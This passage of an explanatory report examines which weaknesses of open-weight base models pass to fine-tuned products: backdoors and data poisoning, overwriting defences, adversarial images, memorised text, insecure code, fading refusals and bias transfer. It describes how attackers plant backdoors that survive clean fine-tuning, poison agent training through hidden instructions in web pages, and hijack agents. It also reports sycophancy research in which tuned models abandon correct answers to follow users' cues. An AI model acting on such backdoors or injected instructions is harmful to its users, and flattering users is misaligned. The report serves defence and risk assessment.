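A backdoor's initial strength clearly affects how well it survives further training. Zhan and colleagues made versions of a model that had similar gradient totals but backdoors of different strengths. After the same clean fine-tuning, the weakest backdoor kept an attack success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. This may partly explain why Boisvert and colleagues' heavily poisoned agents kept their backdoors so well.

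In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor survived better when retraining changed the weights less. When they retrained all the weights on mathematics and programming without any film reviews, even the backdoor designed to last fell to 67%. It returned to 100% when they mixed clean reviews back in or froze part of the model. Developers use both techniques to preserve what a model has already learned, and here they also preserved the backdoor. A small adapter like the one the claims company trains might preserve a backdoor for the same reason, though that is a guess from these results.

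Reinforcement learning may also have done so little partly because it made smaller changes to the model. Zhan and colleagues ran it for 150 updates, compared with 3,000 for fine-tuning, and its learning rate, the setting that scales each update, peaked at a hundredth of the fine-tuning rate. They leave the mechanism open.

Clean data has the most effect when it directly contradicts the backdoor. Two of Zhan and colleagues' experimental versions misbehaved on most inputs, with or without the trigger, and clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor from both almost immediately. This may be because each clean example showed the model the right response to an input on which it was misbehaving. But the gradient total was also negative in both versions, so the cause isn't certain. A well-hidden backdoor avoids this correction because the trigger never appears in the clean data. That would explain why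 the backdoor stayed 100% effective after Boisvert and colleagues retrained an agent on a cleaned copy of its own dataset.

Further training on the same clean data may not help much either. Zhan and colleagues trained their 7-billion model on the original clean examples for another 3,100 updates, and the attack success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. When they switched to examples the model hadn't seen, the rate fell to 2%. But the new examples were failed attempts at coding tasks, while the originals were successful ones, and this training also ran longer than the comparison run. It isn't clear which difference mattered, or whether the model still performed its tasks well.

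An attacker who wants a backdoor to last tries to improve the first and last terms in the equation by making the backdoor stronger and aligning its gradient with the clean task's. In Zhan and colleagues' models, the preparation raised the gradient total from negative to slightly positive at all three model sizes. Cui and colleagues instead chose the trigger to make the two gradients similar. In their smallest model, similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, and the backdoor's success rate after clean fine-tuning rose from 70% to 100%.

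The equation describes a single small step, so it can't reliably predict the result of thousands of steps. According to the equation, a similarity of 0.20 should have strengthened the backdoor slightly, but the backdoor weakened. Cui and colleagues measured gradients at only one point inside the model, which may explain the mismatch.

Some of the variation has no good explanation yet. In an earlier version of Zhan and colleagues' experiment, which divided the data differently, the ordinary backdoor kept a success rate of 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. Some of the attacker's data overlapped with the developer's in the earlier version, but the examples used to plant the backdoor shared only two complete sequences with the developer's data, though the same tasks may have appeared in both more often.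 If dividing the data differently can change the results this much, no single percentage from these papers is a safe estimate for another model.

### Overwriting a backdoor on purpose

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try more than ordinary fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues tested a defence in which the developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the attacker's backdoor will disappear too. They tried this on Qwen3-8B, an agent model with 8 billion weights, using backdoors that made the model take actions such as deleting files, changing passwords or transferring money.

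Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. The first survived intact in 15% and partly in another 10%. In the remaining 19%, the attacker's trigger set off the developer's planted behaviour instead of the attacker's, which Huang and colleagues call rerouting. For example, a model that used to transfer money when it saw the name of a certain city might now create a calendar event.

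The original behaviour never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages. Huang and colleagues think the new training overwrites the link between that type of trigger and the action. Developers don't know what type of trigger the attacker chose, so they can't rely on matching it.

Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed most of what was left. The attacker's success rate ended up below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when the researchers taught the model to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they taught it to point out the trigger and refuse.

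This is a better result than ordinary fine-tuning usually gives, but it isn't guaranteed. If the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, adding the developer's own backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues also used a technique to estimate which words each layer of one treated model was steering towards. The model responded properly to the old trigger, but words related to the trigger still showed up in its middle layers. So a backdoor can stop working without disappearing, and nobody knows how easily later training might bring it back.

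### What it takes to plant a backdoor

Pre-training text may be the easiest place for an outsider to add poisoned data, because laboratories collect much of it from the public web. An attacker only has to publish pages and wait for somebody to collect them. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant, at about 250, across the model sizes they tested, even as the training sets grew. In a training set of a billion documents, 250 would be 0.000025%.

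Zhan and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether a backdoor planted during pre-training survives later training. Studies including one by Souly and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data weakens backdoors, but a 2025 study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that the effects of poisoned pre-training data can persist.

Fine-tuning is just as vulnerable to poisoned data. In Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service experiments, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of about 1%, and 100 gave 97%. Their web agents needed 225 before the attack worked. Wen and colleagues' length trigger reached an average success rate of 91% with 90 examples. One contributor to a shared dataset could supply this many.

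The attacker may not need access to the dataset. Many developers collect training examples by recording a strong agent as it browses websites. Boisvert and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the pages and tools that such an agent used. The agent sometimes followed them, and those recordings went into the training data for a smaller agent. The smaller agent then followed the same instructions in 100% of customer-service tasks and about 92% of web tasks, compared with 17% and 41% without the poisoned training.

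A small team can alter a finished model. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the altered model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, it leaked a project's credentials after the trigger appeared. They wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice" if a company had a model like this.

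AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five major models with one small fine-tune each. The trigger is a concept rather than a fixed phrase, which made the backdoor harder to train but also means there is no particular string of text to search for.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing only a small fraction of a model's weights. Some newer models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, have a built-in memory that they use to recall what they learned in training. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe showed that changes to this memory could plant a lasting backdoor, in an attack they call BadEngram. According to Help Net Security, the changes in one controlled experiment affected about 0.02% of the model's parameters. In a separate test, the researchers confined a backdoor to the memory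 of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Fine-tuning that doesn't change the memory might therefore leave the backdoor in place, but Help Net Security doesn't report a success rate after clean fine-tuning.

### From the laboratory to real products

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoor themselves. Wen and colleagues say they didn't test any deployed commercial system, and Zhan and colleagues kept their models in controlled test environments. ProjectDiscovery came closest to real conditions because it ran its altered model in a tool that programmers use, but the company made that model as a demonstration and did not find it in circulation.

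The experiments show that an attacker could plant a backdoor that survives a developer's fine-tuning. They don't establish whether anyone has done this to a widely used model. A lack of public cases would be weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor is hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

An attacker also has reasons to prefer other methods. The fake OpenAI release that HiddenLayer found needed only an ordinary script, which worked as soon as a victim ran it. A backdoor in the weights works only if somebody chooses the altered model and builds a product on it, the backdoor survives their training, and the trigger reaches the finished product. The product also needs permission to do what the attacker wants. An agent that can't contact outside servers can't upload a password file to one, though Boisvert and colleagues note that an attacker could aim for something else, such as deleting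 data or changing who has access to it.

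## Which weaknesses carry over without anyone planting them?

Base models already have weaknesses that fine-tuning often leaves in place, so an attacker may not need to plant any. A product can misread images altered to fool its base model, recite text that the base model memorised, or write insecure code because the base model did. Safeguards such as refusals are less durable, and a developer can accidentally weaken them by fine-tuning on harmless data.

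### Inputs made to fool the base model

Suppose the claims assistant also looks at photographs of damaged cars. A claimant could change a photograph so slightly that a person would notice nothing, yet the model would take a scratched door for a wrecked one. Researchers call the changed photograph an adversarial input. If $x$ is the original, $y$ its correct label and $M(x)$ the label the model gives, then an adversarial version $x'$ meets three conditions:

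$$M(x) = y, \qquad M(x') \neq y, \qquad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The last condition limits how much any pixel value can change, for example to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses a specific wrong answer $t$ and needs $M(x') = t$.

An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which changes to an image will fool it. The claims company keeps its own weights private, but anyone can download the base model. A simple image product computes $M(x) = g(f(x))$. The base model $f$ turns the picture into a list of numbers describing its features, and $g$, which the developer added, turns those features into an answer. Fine-tuning usually changes $f$ only a little, so a photograph that produces misleading features in the public $f$ will probably do the same in the company's private version, and $g$ computes its answer only from those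 features.

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested whether inputs designed to fool one model also fool others fine-tuned from the same base. They built 352 image classifiers from 21 families of public base models, using four fine-tuning techniques and four datasets, and ran about 20,000 comparisons. They also made inputs using only the base model, without knowing how the developer had fine-tuned it. These inputs worked better than a strong attack that repeatedly queries the finished product, and nearly as well as attacks with full access to its weights. Query attacks of this kind can need 1,000 to 100,000 queries, which a provider might notice, while an attacker with the base model can prepare the input on his own computer.

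In that study, Arakelyan and colleagues count every wrong answer to an altered image as a success, so an attack on a classifier that already misreads 10% of ordinary photographs would start with a success rate of about 10%. They also cite a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, which found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular input would fool an unseen model. A high average success rate is therefore more useful to an attacker who can submit many claims than to one with a single chance.

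They never tested inputs made on an unrelated base, so their experiment doesn't show that a shared base makes the difference. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for language models in *One Leak Away*, using five fine-tuned versions of each base. They found that inputs designed to get past a base model's refusals worked significantly better on its own fine-tuned versions than inputs made on unrelated models. The attacker in their study never contacts the finished product and only needs to know which public model it came from. Many developers state this on the model card.

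Hiding the base model's name would not be enough, though. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers used several public versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to alter images that then fooled closed commercial models with no known descent from those versions. The researchers suggest that the changes alter the concept a picture conveys rather than exploit a quirk of one model. If so, any model that represents images much as CLIP does would be vulnerable. Common kinds of image degradation didn't remove the effect, though the attack sometimes failed. Sharing a base raises the risk, but a company that trained its own model from scratch could still be exposed.

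Products can share the weakness even when they do different jobs. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, showed that an attack on CLIP and similar image models affected classification, captioning, image search, object segmentation and depth estimation. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, likewise disturbed a base model's features without targeting a particular task, then measured the effect on several. Both attacks make a product perform badly, whereas *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) sets a harder goal, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance without knowing what the product is for. A claimant who wants a payout needs something closer to this, since a random error could just as easily reduce the payment.

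### Text the base model memorised

If a passage, such as a newspaper article or a file from a software project, appears often in the pre-training data, a model can learn to predict it by storing it almost word for word. Researchers usually call a passage $s$ extractable if some opening text $p$ makes the model continue with $s$.

Fine-tuning removes some of this memorised text. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports an experiment on models that write software. The researchers extracted samples of pre-training code from the base models, then fine-tuned the models for three passes through new data. Afterwards, they could still extract about 70% of the samples.

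Fine-tuning mostly removed memorised text that a company wouldn't worry about. StarCoder2-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, had memorised 68.55% of the software licences in the test before fine-tuning and 6.45% afterwards. Licences are public boilerplate, so reproducing one seldom harms anybody. Code that mainly holds data was the most persistent category, and it seems more likely to contain something private. More training may not help much. StarCoder2-3B reproduced 8.7% of samples exactly after one pass through the new data, 10% after two and about the same after three.

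Fine-tuning can also expose memorised text that the original model would not output. Laboratories train chat models to answer like an assistant, which makes them less likely to continue an arbitrary document. This training hides memorised text without deleting it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) reports that researchers who fine-tuned ChatGPT to weaken this training recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles that came from OpenAI's earlier training, not from the fine-tuning data. The essay calls it very plausible that the same approach would reveal huge amounts of undiscovered copyrighted text in leading models, but this is a prediction.

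These findings are compatible because training on new material overwrites some stored passages and can also undo the learned behavior that kept the model from reciting others. A downstream developer could cause either effect unintentionally. If the laboratory reports that its chat model almost never recites its training data, the claims company can't assume the same of its fine-tuned version. The company would have to repeat the extraction test, and without the laboratory's data it would have to guess which passages to look for.

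### Insecure code

Language models learn to program from existing code, including code with security holes. Suppose the claims company fine-tunes its model to write software for the insurer's website. The fine-tuning examples might teach the model the company's layout and naming conventions without changing how its code handles passwords, so any insecure method it learned in pre-training would remain.

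CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) measured how irrelevant details about the customer affected the security of code written by DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The security firm combined 50 programming tasks with 121 customer descriptions, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. It ran the published weights itself so that filters on DeepSeek's own service couldn't influence the answers.

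With no such description, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Each description produced 250 programs, so 68 of the Tibet programs were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the 19% rate. A few gaps that large could arise by chance among 121 descriptions. The stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement all led to significantly less secure code.

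Another language model graded the programs. CrowdStrike compared its grades with a person's on 85 responses and found it 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code. That accuracy is enough to detect a large difference, provided the grader makes the same mistakes whether or not a program mentions Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't name the two Western models it used for comparison, so that part of the study is hard for outsiders to repeat.

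The pattern resembles a backdoor with political words as the trigger, but CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow Chinese content rules may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities, and that this association may have spread to programming. It says it does not have enough information to establish the cause.

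In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the answer in detail. No outside filter was running, so the refusals came from the model's weights, and anyone who builds on those weights starts with the same tendency. CrowdStrike also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and it showed largely the same biases, often more strongly. This is some evidence that biases are inherited, but CrowdStrike didn't test any products that other companies had fine-tuned from R1.

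The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested the same family of models for security weaknesses other than insecure code. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. One of the weaknesses tested was agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading US models. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' login details. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common method of getting round refusals,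 compared with 8% for the US models.

These gaps are large enough that a developer choosing a base model for an agent should take them seriously. They don't show that Chinese or open-weight models are less secure in general, because all the Chinese models came from one company and gpt-oss was the only US model with public weights. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says CAISI ran the weights locally. It presumably had to use the closed US models through their makers' services, where extra filters may have improved the results. The evaluation also had a political purpose. It followed a presidential plan requiring CAISI to assess Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary introduced it as a comparison of American and "adversary AI".

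Others object to treating the problem as specific to Chinese or open models. Help Net Security describes research on Chinese models by F5 Labs, which lists Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and France's Mistral among the alternatives and says that none is free of security limitations. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation argues that closed models have vulnerabilities too, and that people can fix the ones they can see. Publication does help people find flaws, but models already built from a flawed one don't receive the fix automatically.

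### Refusals that fade during adaptation

Downstream developers cannot safely assume that a laboratory's safety training survives fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning chat models on common, harmless datasets made them more willing to answer harmful requests. Deliberately harmful examples did more damage, and ten of them were enough to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model.

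Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals but can leave a backdoor intact. One possible reason is that ordinary training data never contains the backdoor's trigger, whereas refusing depends on how the model classifies every request. Every example in a typical fine-tuning dataset shows the assistant doing what the user asked, which may make the model more compliant in general.

The claims company could miss the change if its developers measured only how well the model handles claims. Suppose the laboratory's model refuses 490 of 500 harmful test requests and gets 81% of practice claims right, and after fine-tuning it refuses 430 and gets 88% right. The developers would see a clear improvement, although the model now answers 70 of the harmful requests instead of 10.

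Merging and compression can have the same result. The hobbyist who averaged two models might have chosen a second model with weaker refusals. Compression rounds every weight, and someone who checks only that the smaller model still answers insurance questions could miss a change in what it refuses. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warned in October 2026 that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its task performance intact. The warning gives no rate for any of these methods, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much protection a particular model has lost.

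People also remove safeguards on purpose. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who calls the safeguards of open-weight models "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. That is fair for determined attackers but too strong for the claims company, whose customers can't alter the weights and may never try to get around a refusal. A partly effective safeguard is still worth having and testing in that setting.

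Researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes training methods that help a model resist learning harmful behaviour from a few examples. It concludes that none gives reliable assurance for a model that anyone can modify.

### The controls that pass to the company

The organisation running an open-weight model usually has to deal with these weaknesses once the model is in use. On 16 October 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper on this problem. The paper sorts the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias) and divides these into 30 more specific types.

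According to Help Net Security, its main argument is that open and closed models share many risks but differ in who provides the controls. Without a provider's filters and monitoring, the claims company has to supply its own or have none. The same applies to limits on how fast a customer sends requests and to investigations of abuse, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also lists as controls.

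The paper advises companies to establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves, and to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk. After deployment, they should watch for new variants, changes to the repositories that distribute the model and newly reported vulnerabilities. Retraining takes time, so Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend controls that a company can update quickly, including input filters, output checks, rate limits, access restrictions and human oversight.

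These controls work better for some inherited weaknesses than for others. The company can run its usual security checks on code the model writes, block answers that match known copyrighted passages, and put a separate filter in front of the model to catch harmful requests that the model no longer refuses. An altered photograph is harder to stop because a person may see nothing wrong with it. The assistant could still send expensive claims to an employee, who would see only a scratched door in the photograph.

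The cost of running these controls reduces the savings that attract companies to open-weight models. But companies can also benefit from controlling a model's safeguards themselves. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, safeguards on leading closed models blocked part of the investigation because they misclassified reverse engineering as an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

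Microsoft and NVIDIA have since turned the paper's list of risks into tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that on 1 December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a public set of tools for finding weaknesses in a model, training it to reduce them and measuring the effect. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, uses the same list in a safety index that tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. If the index tested only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The claims company could use the index to choose a base model, but it would still have to test its own adapted version.

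## Do a base model's biases reach the products built on it?

Some but not all of a base model's biases reach the products built on it. In experiments, a bias tended to persist when the fine-tuning data was unrelated to it. When the fine-tuning data contained the same prejudice, correcting the base model beforehand made little difference, because fine-tuning reintroduced it.

Researchers call this persistence bias transfer. They disagree about how common it is, partly because they use the word "bias" for several different things.

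### Biased associations and unequal outcomes

Stereotypes in a model don't always lead to unequal treatment, and a product that treats people unequally may show little stereotyping in tests. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) measured the two separately in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, to identify people's occupations from their online biographies.

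To measure bias in the pre-trained model, they compared how strongly it linked an occupation $y$ with "she" and with "he":

$$\mathrm{PRB}_y = \log\frac{p_{y,\text{she}}}{\pi_{y,\text{she}}} - \log\frac{p_{y,\text{he}}}{\pi_{y,\text{he}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to a sentence such as "she is a surgeon", and $\pi$ is the probability with the occupation hidden. Including $\pi$ corrects for one pronoun being more common in general. A score of zero means the model links the occupation equally with both pronouns.

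To measure bias in the finished classifier, they looked at the share of biographies from each occupation that it labelled correctly, called the true positive rate (TPR), and divided the rate for she/her biographies by the rate for he/him ones:

$$\mathrm{TPB}_y = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{y,\text{she/her}}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{y,\text{he/him}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. For surgeons it was about 0.77, meaning the classifier recognised he/him surgeons 1.3 times as often as she/her surgeons. Steed and colleagues had removed the pronouns from the biographies, so the classifier must have picked up gender from other words, such as "mother". A recruiter who used it to search for surgeons would miss a larger share of the women than of the men.

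The claims assistant might associate nursing with women without this affecting any payments. It might also do well on a pronoun test and still reject valid claims written in a particular dialect. Steed and colleagues consider stereotypes inside a model harmful in their own right, but an insurer that wants to know whether it treats its customers equally has to measure the assistant's decisions.

### Biases that the fine-tuning data doesn't touch

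Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain with a very simple classifier why a bias might survive fine-tuning. The classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. If $w$ is the list of weights, $x$ a training example, $y$ its label (0 or 1) and $\sigma$ the function that produces the probability, then the gradient for that example is

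$$\nabla \ell_w(x, y) = \big(\sigma(w^\top x) - y\big)\, x$$

The gradient is always a multiple of $x$, so training on an example can only move the weights in that example's direction. If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes, and the classifier depends on it as much as before. With fewer examples than input features, the weights always stay unchanged in at least one direction. Real networks are more complex, so the equation shows only how a bias could persist, and experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

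Salman and colleagues first planted a bias by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a classifier on the altered collection, then adapted it to other tasks using pictures without yellow squares. Adding a square to a test picture still caused more mistakes than it did in a model adapted from one trained on clean data. The effect was stronger when they retrained only the last layer than when they retrained the whole network. Putting the square on more of the dog pictures didn't make the bias carry over more strongly. In coding agents, however, Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors survived better.

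A developer who knew about the square could add it at random to their own training pictures, so that it no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when Salman and colleagues retrained the whole network, but only reduced it when they froze the earlier layers. They write in their abstract that bias can transfer even when the developer's data is explicitly de-biased, but for the planted bias this is true only when the earlier layers are frozen.

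They also tested more realistic biases. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of celebrities, chosen so that most of the men were old and most of the women young, and it tended to call men old. They then fine-tuned it on photographs of women only, half of them young and half old. It still tended to call men old, whether or not they froze the earlier layers. With those layers frozen, the bias persisted even after fine-tuning on equal numbers of young and old men and women.

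The researchers had exaggerated that bias by selecting the photographs, but in another experiment they used ImageNet unaltered. Models trained on ImageNet associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned one of these models on CIFAR-10, a small set of animal and vehicle pictures that includes no tennis balls, and found that a yellow circle still skewed its answers. The circle didn't have this effect on a model trained only on CIFAR-10. This is close to a real developer's situation, since nobody planted the bias and nothing in the developer's data would have revealed it.

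An adapter like the claims company's changes more than the last layer but leaves the original weights frozen. Salman and colleagues tested only the two extremes, so their results don't show which one an adapter resembles more.

### Biases in the developer's own data

Steed and colleagues tried to prevent unequal outcomes by changing RoBERTa before fine-tuning it. They added random noise to its word representations, applied a method that removes gender from them, and in one version replaced all the pre-trained weights with random ones.

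The classifier's bias hardly changed. Across the 28 occupations, the pattern of bias in a model without pre-training had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern in the normal model (1 would be a perfect match). The classifier still recognised he/him surgeons 1.3 times as often as she/her surgeons, however strongly the researchers applied the gender-removal method.

The most likely reason is that the 400,000 biographies used for fine-tuning contain the same pattern. In a regression analysis, a 10% increase in the prevalence of she/her biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the TPR ratio. Reducing the base model's bias by as much as the gender-removal method did for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in the ratio.

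The base model mattered more in a second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments more often if they mentioned certain groups. Steed and colleagues removed from the fine-tuning data every comment that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, but the pre-trained model's pattern of bias still had a correlation of 0.93 with its pattern before the removal. The model marked the single word "gay" as toxic. When they did the same with a model that had no pre-training, the old pattern disappeared. The paper therefore contains a fairly clear case of bias transfer, although researchers often cite it as evidence against such transfer.

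Correcting the fine-tuning data isn't easy either. Steed and colleagues balanced the biographies so that each occupation had equal numbers with each set of pronouns, but the bias barely changed. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, had more success with BERT, a similar model. They found the 75 words that BERT treats as closest to "he" and "she" and deleted them from the biographies, which reduced the bias in every occupation. But their results don't fully support their title, because in the toxicity task, deleting identity terms reduced bias only in a model without pre-training, as Steed and colleagues had found.

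### Biases that appear during alignment tuning

Alignment tuning, which includes instruction tuning, turns a pre-trained model into a chat model through further training. A bias in the chat model could come from pre-training or from alignment tuning.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping the finetuning data between models. They studied 32 cognitive biases, or systematic departures from rational judgement. In anchoring, for example, a model asked what share of a budget to allocate may give a higher answer if the question first mentions 74%. Each bias score is the difference between the model's answers with and without the misleading detail, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

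The researchers chose two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, partly because instruction tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. On one test of whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is, the tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the tuned T5 scored 0.50. They then trained each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, repeating each combination three times with different random seeds. Models trained on the same data should have similar scores if the instruction data caused the biases, while models with the same base should have similar scores if the base model caused them.

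Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and around 0 when they overlap, was 0.104 when the models were grouped by base, 0.028 by instruction data, and 0.014 at random. Even 0.104 is low, so the base model left much of the variation unexplained. Itzhak and colleagues saw the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so comparing them can't show that the pre-training text was responsible.

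Before instruction tuning, OLMo and T5 scored only 0.04 and −0.03 on the test of believable conclusions. The base model seems to have influenced a bias that it barely showed itself. Itzhak and colleagues call this a latent bias, which instruction tuning brings out.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, give alignment tuning a larger role. They gave models multiple-choice questions with seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the wrong answer it suggested when the cue was present.

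| Model | Flips before alignment tuning | Flips after alignment tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These figures are counts, and a pre-trained model that gets fewer questions right without the cue has fewer answers to flip. That can't explain most of the difference in OLMo-2, for which Gupta and colleagues also report rates. Among questions the model had answered correctly without the cue, it flipped its answer on 5.3% before alignment tuning and 57.7% after the first stage of tuning.

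Qwen is a real exception, since it followed the cues more often before alignment tuning than after. Its makers used earlier chat models to filter its pre-training text and write some of it, so Qwen may have picked up the tendency from those models, but Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this. All the models they studied were small and had to answer with a single letter, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

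The two papers are compatible. A pre-trained model may rarely follow a misleading cue, but its pre-training may still affect how readily it learns to follow one during alignment tuning. Gupta and colleagues didn't swap tuning data between models, so they can't rule out this effect.

The claims company builds on a model that has been through both stages of training, so which stage a bias came from makes little difference to it. If the chat model tends to agree with whatever a user suggests, the company's assistant may start out too willing to accept a claimant's view that the policy covers the damage. The origin matters more to the laboratory, which has to decide which stage to change.

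### Why the findings can differ

Gender stereotypes seem to come mainly from pre-training, unlike the tendency to follow cues. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested models by giving them sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and asking which person the pronoun referred to. For Mistral and Falcon, the pattern of gender bias across 40 occupations was almost the same before and after instruction tuning, with correlations above 0.98.

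They also studied models that developers adapt only by writing a prompt. In all four models they tested, the biases with the prompt and without it had a correlation of at least 0.94. This is not very surprising, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The correlation was weaker for some other kinds of bias, falling to 0.42 for nationality in at least one model.

A high correlation means that the occupations with the most bias beforehand still have the most afterwards, though the bias may be weaker. In Llama 3 70B, a simple prompt reduced the average gap between male and female pronouns from 22% to 10%, while the correlation stayed above 0.94. Researchers could conclude either that the bias transferred or that it more than halved, depending on whether they looked at its pattern or its size. Sivakumar and colleagues think that earlier papers disagreed partly because they measured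 the base model and the product in different ways.

The combination of base model and dataset also matters. In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) fine-tuned two base models on each of 19 Bengali datasets to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Of the 38 resulting models, 61% gave significantly higher scores to texts about men and 24% to texts about women. Since there were only two base models, at least one must have produced some models that favoured men and others that favoured women. Still, models built on BanglaBERT, which was made for Bengali, were generally less biased than those built on the other base model, which was multilingual.

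So one product could inherit some biases and learn others. If the insurer's past claims include almost nothing written in a certain dialect, fine-tuning on them is unlikely to change how the assistant treats that dialect, and a bias from pre-training may remain. If the insurer's staff used to reject too many claims from one district, the assistant can learn that bias from the company's records even if the base model was fair. A less biased base model would help with the dialect bias but do little to prevent the bias against the district.

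### Correcting the base model

If a correction to the base model carried over to the products built on it, one laboratory could reduce bias in thousands of them. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues tested whether corrections carry over in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021). They trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on the names of groups, such as "Muslim". They then fine-tuned the corrected model on new data without trying to reduce bias further, as a downstream developer might.

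The score in the table adds up how far each group's false-alarm rate is from the overall rate, so lower is better. The data came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

| Developer's data | No earlier training on hate speech | Earlier training, no correction | Earlier training with correction | Correction by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, after earlier training on other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
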